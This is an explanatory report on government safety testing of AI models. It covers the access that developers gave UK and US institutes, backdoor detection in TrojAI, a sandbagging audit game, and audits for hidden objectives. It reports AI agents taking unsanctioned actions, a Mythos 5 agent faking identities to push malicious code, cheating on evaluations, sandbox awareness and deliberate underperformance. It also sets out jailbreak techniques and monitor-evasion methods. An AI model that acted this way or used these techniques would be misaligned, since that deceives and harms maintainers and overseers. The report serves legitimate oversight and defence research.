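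UK AISI attacked a prototype in rounds, and OpenAI strengthened it between rounds. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built custom test configurations in response to the institute's findings.

This testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to fix the product's engineering, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. OpenAI used a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitors and measure the improvement. The institute also found settings that let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed these settings, which testers could discover only by attacking the whole product end to end.

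OpenAI reports that by the end, UK AISI considered the full moderation system substantially stronger. The testers could still find universal attacks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags while developing the attacks. A real attacker who set off that many flags would probably have lost their account. OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

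The same post describes work by CAISI that needed less special access. The American centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand the system's architecture, and later attacked the released product. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

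CAISI's team knew it had succeeded when it gained control of the agent's computer. A team searching for an implanted loyalty would have no such clear sign of success.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Testers from UK AISI and US CAISI attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a defence system for detecting and preventing jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after deployment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mostly treats the two teams as one, so readers usually can't tell which team found what. It does show that Anthropic gave CAISI more than NIST's announcements describe.

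Anthropic supplied models at every level of protection, from no safeguards to the full set. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. Helpful-only variants also served as a baseline. If a jailbroken model gives a vague or wrong answer about a pathogen, testers can ask the helpful-only variant the same question to see whether the jailbreak weakened the answer or the model lacks the knowledge.

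The testers also saw the classifiers' scores directly. Suppose a classifier blocks any message that scores above 0.5, and a tester's first attempt scores 0.97 and a reworded one 0.81. Both are blocked, but the tester can see from the scores that the second came closer to getting through, and can keep improving it or have a program do so thousands of times. The government teams built automated systems that refined their attacks, and one of these turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. By February 2026, UK AISI was publishing Boundary Point Jailbreaking, its own automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

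Some successful attacks were simple. Testers could bypass the early classifiers entirely by adding a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Other attacks disguised harmful requests with ciphers or swapped characters, or broke a harmful string into harmless-looking pieces and scattered them through a longer text. Anthropic patched the false-review weakness and improved its detection of disguised text. One universal jailbreak encoded the harmful exchange so well that the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of patching the single example.

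Anthropic also gave the testers its safeguard designs, records of known vulnerabilities, and detailed content policies with specific prohibited requests. The teams were in daily contact at critical points. Anthropic concluded that deeper access leads to more sophisticated findings, which agrees with what Casper and colleagues had argued in 2024. However, this is a participant's judgement, and neither company ran the same test with a second team that had less access.

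The two accounts cover these forms of access:

| Kind of access | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards still in development | documented | documented |
| Variants with guardrails removed | documented | documented |
| Some or all safeguards switched off | documented | documented |
| Signals from the safety monitor | its chain of thought | classifier scores |
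| Internal safeguard policies | documented | documented |
| The main model's raw chain of thought | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Token probabilities | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Fine-tuning | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Activations and gradients | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Full weights | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Training data | not mentioned | not mentioned |

These posts are long and specific, and both companies wanted credit for their openness, so "not mentioned" is stronger evidence here that a kind of access wasn't given than it was in NIST's short press releases. However, the posts cover only safeguard testing, and the companies may have allowed other kinds of access in other projects.

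The testers saw much of the system around the model, but neither account mentions access to the model's internals. Their access to the models would fall within AL1, the lowest level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. Some of the documented access would still help in a search for an allegiance. For example, if a product refuses to criticise a particular politician, a tester who can switch the filters off one by one can find out whether the refusal comes from a filter or from the model.

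### Access in 2026

UK AISI continued to test models with safeguards switched off. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran 122 cyber tests in which it disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the models internet access to measure their full abilities. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities online to persuade a maintainer to approve it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm.

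The incident matters for future access because a developer asked for something more sensitive, such as a copy of its weights, will want to know how safely the institute handles what it already has. On 1 October the institute published an account of the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

The institute has also had access to unfinished models. In November 2025 it reported testing a pre-release snapshot, or saved copy, of Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints, which are also saved copies, since GPT-4. An early copy gives testers time to work and the developer time to act on their findings. In a search, an early copy would be most useful alongside the final version, since a tester could compare the two and look for behaviour that appeared late in training.

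By July 2026 the institute was also attacking the monitors that frontier developers use inside their own companies, which are different from the filters on a public chatbot, according to its list of posts. These monitors matter to the question of allegiance if they watch AI agents that work on the developer's own systems, where an agent with a hidden loyalty could do a lot of damage. The work required a developer to show the institute part of its internal defences, but not any model's activations.

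The institute has researchers who work with models' internals. In July 2025 it introduced a programme on "white box control", which studies how to oversee AI systems using information about what happens inside them. In October 2026 it reported on filtering the training data of open-weight protein models as a safeguard, and found that the effect might not survive fine-tuning. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, so such work shows that the institute has the skill to use deeper access, but isn't evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has granted any.

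OpenAI supports outside assessors publishing detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". If UK AISI publishes on similar terms, it may have had forms of access that it can't describe.

### Tests of a model's intentions

Besides studying misuse, UK AISI runs alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts against the intentions of the people it works for. In November 2025 it reported such tests on Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot. In April 2026 it described how it tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and published methods for studying how a model's surroundings affect its tendency to disobey users. In July it reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

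After the July incident, the institute investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack on the open-source project, and published its findings on 23 October. In the meantime, it built simulations to test whether other models would do something similar. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, carried out unsanctioned attacks in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

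None of the summaries in the institute's list, which runs to 26 October 2026, describes a search for a hidden principal. Summaries that short could easily omit one, and the institute might keep such a search secret. The alignment tests it does describe look for other problems, such as sabotage of safety research. A model trained to protect the business interests of its developer's chief executive would pass if the research didn't affect those interests, because it would have no reason to sabotage the work. To catch it, the testers would have to give it tasks in which the executive stood to gain or lose, then repeat them with somebody else's name in place of the executive's.

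Other projects are closer to the subject. In September 2025 the institute published a large study of what chatbots tell people who use them for political information, which might reveal a crude slant towards one party. Nine days later, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, it reported that creating a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data may be easier than researchers had believed. This gives governments more reason to search commercial models for backdoors, but the study was about how an attacker would insert one. The institute has also run an exercise in which auditors tried to identify models trained to underperform deliberately.

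In April 2026 the institute described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research done there. A model with similar skills could use them to hide an implanted allegiance from government testers who can only prompt it. Concealing the test better would help, as would giving testers access to the model's activations.

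### The dispute of September and October 2026

In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreigners from using them. UK AISI was running Mythos 5 by late July, so any interruption to its access was short. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee still warned in a July report that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for access, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

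On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only, without first giving it to UK AISI to test. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on a Financial Times report. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in government.

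De Zoete played the matter down in a letter to the Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", so the institute was not a special case. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. In its launch post, Anthropic spoke of coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad as soon as possible, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, from the Greek news site enikos.gr.

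On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a senior administration official and one other person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment.

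The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was also among the officials who had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The senior official said that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The British test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier seems to conflict with that policy, unless US agencies had already finished with Astra or the White House had made an exception.

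It isn't clear how many models the institute didn't receive. ITPro linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which the companies had launched two days before Politico's report, but neither company confirmed this. Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute's director has acknowledged not receiving.

The news reports describe a request and don't cite any legal order behind it. The request seems to have been enough for Anthropic, which had so far complied, according to Mint. Refusing would have angered an administration that had restricted the company's exports three months earlier. UK AISI had no comparable leverage over either company and could offer only useful testing and a good working relationship.

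In April 2024 the UK institute and its American counterpart agreed to share research, staff and access to models, but the agreement didn't protect the UK institute's access to closed American models. A White House office outside both institutes could still ask a developer to stop providing access. The two institutes were still working together in July 2026, when they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that neither needed permission to test.

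The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had backed down within three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters' requests for comment. The next day Narayan announced that Britain had worked with the US government to "retain access" for the institute to the most powerful models before release. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together.

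In Bloomberg's account of the speech, carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan was asked how long the arrangement would last. He said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported whether those included Mythos 5.1, or what the testers would be allowed to do with the models.

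## Government tests with full weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a government does not have to negotiate for access. Government bodies have worked with full weights in at least three settings. CAISI has tested commercial Chinese models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme, in which teams looked for backdoors that the organisers had planted in models. At UK AISI, one group of researchers trained models to underperform and another group tried to identify those models.

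### How CAISI ran the Chinese models

The law and policy journal Just Security counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. These appear to cover three DeepSeek models (September 2025), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025), DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (July 2026) and Kimi K3 (July 2026, tested with UK AISI). The two July reports came out after White House officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing assessments, so the instruction evidently still allowed some work on Chinese models.

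CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. The centre downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, and of the DeepSeek models it used for comparison, from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using APIs from the Chinese companies or other hosts. It chose a version of GLM-5.2 with the weights rounded to eight bits instead of sixteen, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. To check its set-up, it repeated two benchmarks for which Z.ai had published scores and got matching results. CAISI had run DeepSeek V4 Pro in much the same way in April 2026.

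A tester with its own copy of a model knows that no outside filter is editing the answers. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally in the first evaluation, so the political censorship it found seems to be part of the model. However, the results apply only to the downloaded copy. CAISI warns that tests through the companies' APIs might produce different results, and DeepSeek's own app may use different weights or extra filters.

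NIST wrote in May 2026 that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, but it left open how much access CAISI gets to those models. The GLM-5.2 report describes one case. For comparison with GLM-5.2, CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through cloud-based APIs. The filters around the models were disabled, but the models' own trained refusals were still active. CAISI therefore had only black-box access in this case, though it may have had more when it tested models before release.

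CAISI had the full weights of GLM-5.2, but it could have run every test it reported through an API, since each one involved giving the model a prompt or task and scoring the response. The report mentions abliteration, a way of removing refusals from an open-weight model. This typically involves comparing the model's activations on requests it refuses and requests it answers, finding the direction in which they differ, and editing the weights so that the model can no longer use that direction. CAISI did not test any model altered in this way. Its summaries of the DeepSeek and Kimi K2 evaluations don't mention reading activations or searching the weights for a backdoor either.

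CAISI didn't need anyone's permission for such a search, so a lack of access can't explain why it published none. The small budget and the lack of a reliable method may each be part of the reason. Someone in government may also have done the work in secret. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) issued a joint report on Chinese models that has a classified annex. The public part includes a finding that the models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

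### Measuring agreement with the Chinese Communist Party

In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", an instruction that Khanna (2026) quotes in a letter to the Commerce Department. CAISI published measurements of this in both of its 2025 evaluations.

In its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI asked models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. It then checked the answers for Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading. Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent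 for the American models. CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American ones. That is close to the difference for V3.1 in Chinese, but in English V3.1's rate was only about double the American models' rate.

For each question it put to Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI listed Chinese Communist Party talking points and measured the percentage that the model's answer agreed with. The average over all questions, which CAISI called the "CCP alignment score", was about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. These scores aren't comparable with those in the earlier DeepSeek report because CAISI had since added questions and talking points. On the new set, DeepSeek's R1-0528 was about as censored in Chinese as Kimi.

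A tester who questioned Kimi only in English would have seen about a quarter of the slant that appears in Chinese. The prompt's language acts as a crude trigger that testers could easily think to try. An attacker hiding an allegiance would choose a rarer trigger. They would also probably train the model to give balanced answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, since a suspicious tester would ask about that first. The slant CAISI measured is hardly a secret, because Chinese regulations openly require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

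The test can easily be run on closed models because it needs only prompts and replies, and CAISI ran it on GPT-5 and Opus 4 as a baseline. But it checks for allegiance to only one principal, the Chinese Communist Party. An American model that favoured its developer's chief executive, or an American politician, would score close to zero on a list of the party's talking points. CAISI would have to write new questions for each suspected principal.

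The published 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no measurements of party narratives, and CAISI and UK AISI's preliminary test of Kimi K3 covered cyber operations. CAISI may have continued the political tests without publishing the results.

CAISI's security tests give only indirect evidence about a model's allegiance. In 2025, CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that someone had inserted into the material they were given. GLM-5.2 did much better, and none of the publicly available attacks worked on it. Being easy to hijack is a serious fault, but it isn't evidence of loyalty to a particular party, because the model will follow anyone who can get a message to it. The fault may even make a backdoor unnecessary, since an attacker can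 take over the agent with an email.

Someone who holds a model's weights can try to remove a bias by retraining, but this may not work. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence*, which a Swedish government agency published, reports that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the political guidance embedded in them. Those developers knew what they wanted to remove. Removing an allegiance that nobody has identified would be harder, and there would be no obvious way to check whether the retraining had worked.

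### TrojAI: looking for backdoors in the weights

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 and started work in 2020. NIST ran tests for it alongside several research laboratories. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the programme's final account and uses "Trojan" to mean a backdoor.

The programme concentrated on finished models. Organisations often get a model from a vendor or a public website and can't see how it was trained, so the detection methods had to work without the training data. The programme did not cover methods for finding poisoned examples in a dataset.

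The organisers trained many models, planted backdoors in some and kept part of the collection hidden. Teams from universities and research companies wrote software that took a model as input and estimated how likely it was to contain a backdoor. The testers ran this software on the hidden models and checked its estimates against which models actually had backdoors. The programme began with image classifiers and later added language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and agents that learn by trial and error. A second phase, from 2022, also covered removing backdoors. Work on large language models became possible once Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023.

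Most of the detectors took one of two approaches. The first, weight analysis, examines the suspect model's weights without running the model on any input. The tester starts with a reference set of similar models already known to be clean or tampered with. Software reduces each model's weights to a list of statistics, such as how large the biggest weights in a layer are or how unevenly the weights' sizes are spread. A classifier then learns which statistics tend to differ between clean and tampered models. The tester computes the same statistics for the suspect model, and the classifier estimates whether it has been tampered with.

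A detector that compares weights position by position could mistake a harmless reordering for tampering. If two units in a layer swap places and keep their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. The detector's statistics therefore need to stay the same when units change places. A team at the research institute SRI International worked on detectors that learn features with this property.

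Weight analysis is fast and takes little compute. Reese and colleagues found that it worked best on smaller models for which the teams had reference sets, and much worse on large, complex ones, where the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. A small backdoor changes relatively little of what a big model has learned, and ordinary differences between training runs can easily hide it.

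Trigger inversion, the other approach and the one Neural Cleanse takes, starts from an output and works back to the input that would cause it. Suppose an image classifier labels any picture "bird" if the picture contains a certain sticker. The tester doesn't know about the sticker, but can take some ordinary pictures, add the same random patch to each, and compute the gradient with respect to the patch. This shows how each pixel of the patch should change to make "bird" more likely. The tester changes the pixels slightly, computes the gradient again and repeats this many times. In a typical version, the search looks for the patch *t* that makes this sum as small as possible:

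*L*(*f*(*x* + *t*), *y*) + *λ* · size(*t*)

Here *f* is the model, *x* an ordinary picture, *y* the suspected output and *L* the error, which falls as the model becomes more certain of *y*. The second term penalises large patches, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the search could replace the whole picture with a bird. The tester runs the search once for every label. If "bird" needs a patch of six pixels and every other label needs about a hundred, someone has probably planted a shortcut to "bird".

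The search is harder with text because no word lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so the tester can't move from one to the other in small steps. A common solution is to let each position in the trigger hold a weighted mixture of many tokens, adjust the mixture using the gradient, and then force it towards a single token. For a classifier that answers only "positive" or "negative", the tester needs two searches. A chatbot has no fixed list of answers, so the tester must first guess what harmful text the trigger produces.

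Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially in the later phases, when the models were larger. It also needed far more computing power than weight analysis. Neither approach carried over easily between kinds of models, and teams that moved from image models to language models had to do significant new work.

They write that for large language models, the number of possible inputs, together with triggers such as an abstract concept or the course of a conversation, makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". An attacker implanting an allegiance would want the same kinds of triggers, since the model has to recognise situations in which it can help its principal. TrojAI ended before developers released open-weight reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, so it doesn't cover models that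 work through a problem in writing before answering.

That conclusion may be too broad for a tester with a good lead. If intelligence suggests that a particular company tampered with a model, the tester can choose outputs that would benefit that company and search for inputs that produce them. The search would still miss a lot, but the tester would no longer have to guess which of all the harmful outputs a chatbot might write to look for.

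Clean models also make detection harder. TrojAI's researchers found that models often learn shortcuts nobody planted. If most of the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, for example, a model may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a "natural trojan" much like a planted one, and a detector can't easily tell the difference. In a chatbot, the equivalent might be a tendency to praise a famous politician warmly, learned from newspapers.

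False alarms matter more outside a competition because tampered models are presumably rare there. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of tampered models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If one commercial model in a hundred has a hidden allegiance, only about 16 per cent of the models it flags will have one, so a government that accused a developer on that evidence would usually be wrong.

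Nobody outside the company that developed a closed frontier model has a reference set of similar models known to be clean, and this is a bigger obstacle than access. Trigger inversion wouldn't require handing over the weights, because the developer could compute gradients for the government on its own servers. A tester with fine-tuning access could make a substitute reference set by planting backdoors in some copies of the model and leaving others alone. But if the original already had an implanted allegiance, the "clean" copies would have it too, and the detector would learn to treat it as normal. Earlier checkpoints from the developer would help only if the tester could be sure they predated the tampering.

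The programme's mitigation methods could reduce the threat from a backdoor once it is found, but Reese and colleagues describe removing it completely without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem. They recommend that organisations not only test a model but also check where it and its data came from, and monitor it after deployment.

### An exercise with models trained to underperform

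*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that UK AISI carried out with Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Sandbagging is when a model conceals what it can do, for example by failing a test of biological knowledge so that its developer thinks it is safe to release. Unlike TrojAI, whose detectors were automatic, the exercise tested what people could do with several methods and limited time.

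A red team of three or four people produced five models. Some were underperformers, which did badly on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, their scores had to rise by at least 10 percentage points, to show that they still had the ability. The others, the clean models, could score no more than five points below the models they came from. The red team could also add odd habits to any of the five models, such as switching languages or piling up double negatives, to make clean models look suspicious. Both underperformers in the final game came from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 70 billion weights.

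A blue team of similar size then had to identify the underperformers. It received the five models and their test results, and could compare them with a weaker model it knew to be clean. To win outright, it had to assign a probability of underperformance of at least 90 per cent to every underperformer and no more than 50 per cent to every clean model, and back its accusations with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

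In a practice game, where the red team hardly tried to hide anything, the blue team spent up to 40 person-hours and missed one of the two underperformers. In the harder final game, the blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but couldn't train the models or use gradients. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and accusing all three clean models. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could train the models. It found the underperformer it had missed, but still got only two of the five right, the same score as accusing every model without testing any.

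The methods did not all fail in the same way:

| Method | Access it needs | What it found | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and varying prompts | black-box | caught simple underperformers in the practice game | missed an underperformer in the final game and made clean models look guilty |
| Probes for deception | activations | gave a correct warning about one underperformer on many tests | planted habits such as double negatives caused false alarms |
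| Training on one correct answer from the same test | fine-tuning | restored full performance in every underperformer | sometimes raised clean models' scores too |
| Training on other tests, or training against refusals | fine-tuning | no reliable sign of underperformance | did not restore the hidden ability |

Prompting failed largely because the red team had trained the models to imitate a real weaker model, mistakes included, rather than simply telling them to give wrong answers. Copying the weaker model's next-token probabilities, instead of only the tokens it chose, also helped to fool the black-box methods. So token probabilities, which grey-box access usually adds, may be of little use against an attacker who expects the tester to look at them.

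The probes were significantly better than the black-box methods, but the blue team had trouble deciding how high a score should count as suspicious. It also couldn't easily check whether a probe was detecting deception or just an unusual writing style. After the game, the two teams worked together on more methods that use the model's internals. One was fuzzing, which adds random noise to the internals to see whether the model's performance improves. Another used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into parts that may be easier to interpret. Both showed promise, but by then the researchers knew which models were deceptive, and Taylor and colleagues found no strong evidence that the blue team would have won with these methods.

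Fine-tuning gave the most useful result. The blue team could use up to sixteen example answers from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, and a single one was enough to restore an underperforming model's full ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training before they rely on a capability test. It was less reliable for identifying which models were underperforming, because some models that were not underperforming also improved. The researchers also caution that a password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that comes from a model's own reasoning, and that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

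The fine-tuning method should be the easiest of these to use on a closed frontier model, because the tester doesn't need the weights and training on a handful of examples is affordable even for a very large model. It would make government capability tests more trustworthy. Probes could also work through an interface that exposes activations, but testers would have to recalibrate them for each model. They would have to do this without a smaller version that they knew to be clean, unless they trusted the developer to supply one.

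A search for an implanted allegiance would be harder than this exercise in one important way, because a model with a narrow allegiance behaves normally until its condition appears. The underperformers hid their ability unless they saw the password, so the blue team saw the bad behaviour in ordinary tests and only had to recognise it.

Fine-tuning would probably also help less with secret loyalties. It worked when the training example came from the test on which the model was underperforming, but failed when it came from a different test, so training a secretly loyal model on ordinary conversations is unlikely to bring out the loyalty. The tester would need examples close to the loyal behaviour, and could write them only if they suspected a principal and had some idea of when the model acts for it.

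## An experiment that gave audit teams different access to the same model

UK AISI widened one team's access partway through the sandbagging exercise, whereas an earlier study varied access between teams. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues, from Anthropic and other organisations, trained a language model to pursue and conceal an objective, then asked four teams to identify it. Teams had either both the model's weights and its training data or only API access. Three of the four teams found the objective.

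### The planted objective

Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high predicted ratings. The reward model makes mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them by giving answers that score well but that people don't like. Marks and colleagues trained their model to do this systematically and to hide it.

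One way to plant such an objective is to train a model on invented documents. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, took this method from the 2025 study. Their instructions for generating documents include an example story in which Oxford researchers discover that reward models across the industry share odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. A later fictional study finds that reward models also give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in a model's training. A model that has learned the story and is trained to seek high scores therefore has to keep quiet about such flaws to score well.

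Other researchers have since made an open-source copy of the model. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested the copy for 52 behaviours that serve a single objective. An auditor therefore has many behaviours to notice but has to guess what connects them. For example, an auditor could notice the chocolate and a habit of recommending bottled water without finding their link to the reward model.

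A narrow allegiance would leave far fewer symptoms to notice, whereas this model gave itself away in requests for recipes.

### The access each technique needs

The simplest technique that worked on the model was asking it about many topics and following up on anything strange, which an auditor can do with prompts alone.

A chatbot's training text contains markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. Normally the developer's software adds the marker for the assistant's turn, and the model writes an answer. To sample the user's turn, the auditor instead ends the text with the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model writes what a user might say. Training a model to keep a secret mostly changes what it writes as the assistant, so it may still reveal the secret when writing as the user. Marks and colleagues also used text completion, which removes the markers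 and has the model continue plain text.

Sheshadri and colleagues call both techniques black-box because the auditor can't see the model's internals. However, an ordinary chat interface doesn't let customers control the markers, so the developer has to enable this for the auditor, which makes it grey-box access.

Sparse autoencoders need white-box access. The activations at one point in a large model are a list *h* of several thousand numbers, and each number plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so reading them one by one is of little use. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites *h* as a much longer list *z*, and then tries to rebuild *h* from it:

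*z* = max(0, *Wh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Vz* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to make this sum small over a large number of activations:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* · Σ*zᵢ*

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many entries of *z* at once, so nearly all of them are zero for any one token. As a result, each entry, called a feature, tends to represent something a person can recognise. Researchers, or another language model, label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The auditor runs the suspect model on some prompts, lists the active features and looks for any that seem out of place, such as one for government regulation in a reply about cooking.

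Someone has to train the autoencoder on activations from a lot of text. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has published autoencoders for the open-weight Llama 3.3. For a closed model, the developer would have to supply one or let the auditor collect enough activations to train one.

Searching the training data requires no access to the model. In a semantic search, software turns each document into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor can then search for "AI systems that please their graders" and find documents that never use those words. This method suits a model that learned its objective from documents describing it. But an insider who planted an allegiance in a model could delete the incriminating documents before handing over the rest.

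| Technique | What the auditor must be able to do | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Probing behaviour | send prompts and read replies | black-box |
| Sampling the user's turn | control the markers between speakers | grey-box |
| Text completion | send text without chat formatting | grey-box |
| Sparse autoencoders | read activations | white-box |
| Semantic search of training data | read the data | training-data access |

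### Three teams out of four

The experiment was too small to show that auditors need the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams succeeded, but not what access those teams had. Suppose the team that failed was the only one limited to the API. If access made no difference and the teams were equally good, there was still a one-in-four chance that the single failure would be that team's. The teams probably weren't equally good, either. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) notes that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is close to impossible.

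A team that won with both the weights and the data may have needed only one of them. Separating their effects would take at least four groups (weights only, data only, both, neither), with several teams in each, and nobody could play twice because they would already know the answer. The distinction matters to a government negotiating with a developer, because the developer might agree to one request and refuse the other.

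The game also had no clean models. Taylor and colleagues added some to the sandbagging exercise because earlier games had lacked them, and the team in that exercise accused all three of sandbagging. The teams in the 2025 game couldn't make that mistake, so their results don't show how often these techniques raise false alarms.

### Automated auditors

Software can repeat the same audit any number of times from the same starting point. In July 2025 Anthropic reported on an investigator agent, a language model equipped with chat, interpretability tools and tools for analysing training data. Under realistic conditions the agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and used another layer of software to pool their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent.

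Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning. This is better evidence that deeper access helped than the human result, because the agent's attempts can be repeated with and without a given tool. But Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, so the agent may be unusually well suited to it. The agents also lose track of long investigations in ways people don't, so a tool that helps them may not help people as much. A single agent with all of these tools still failed 87 per cent of the time.

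Two further agents did other parts of an auditor's work. One held hundreds of probing conversations at once and turned up seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to pick them out. The other built tests for a behaviour a researcher described, and 88 per cent of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. An auditor who already suspects a particular principal could use something like the second agent straight away.

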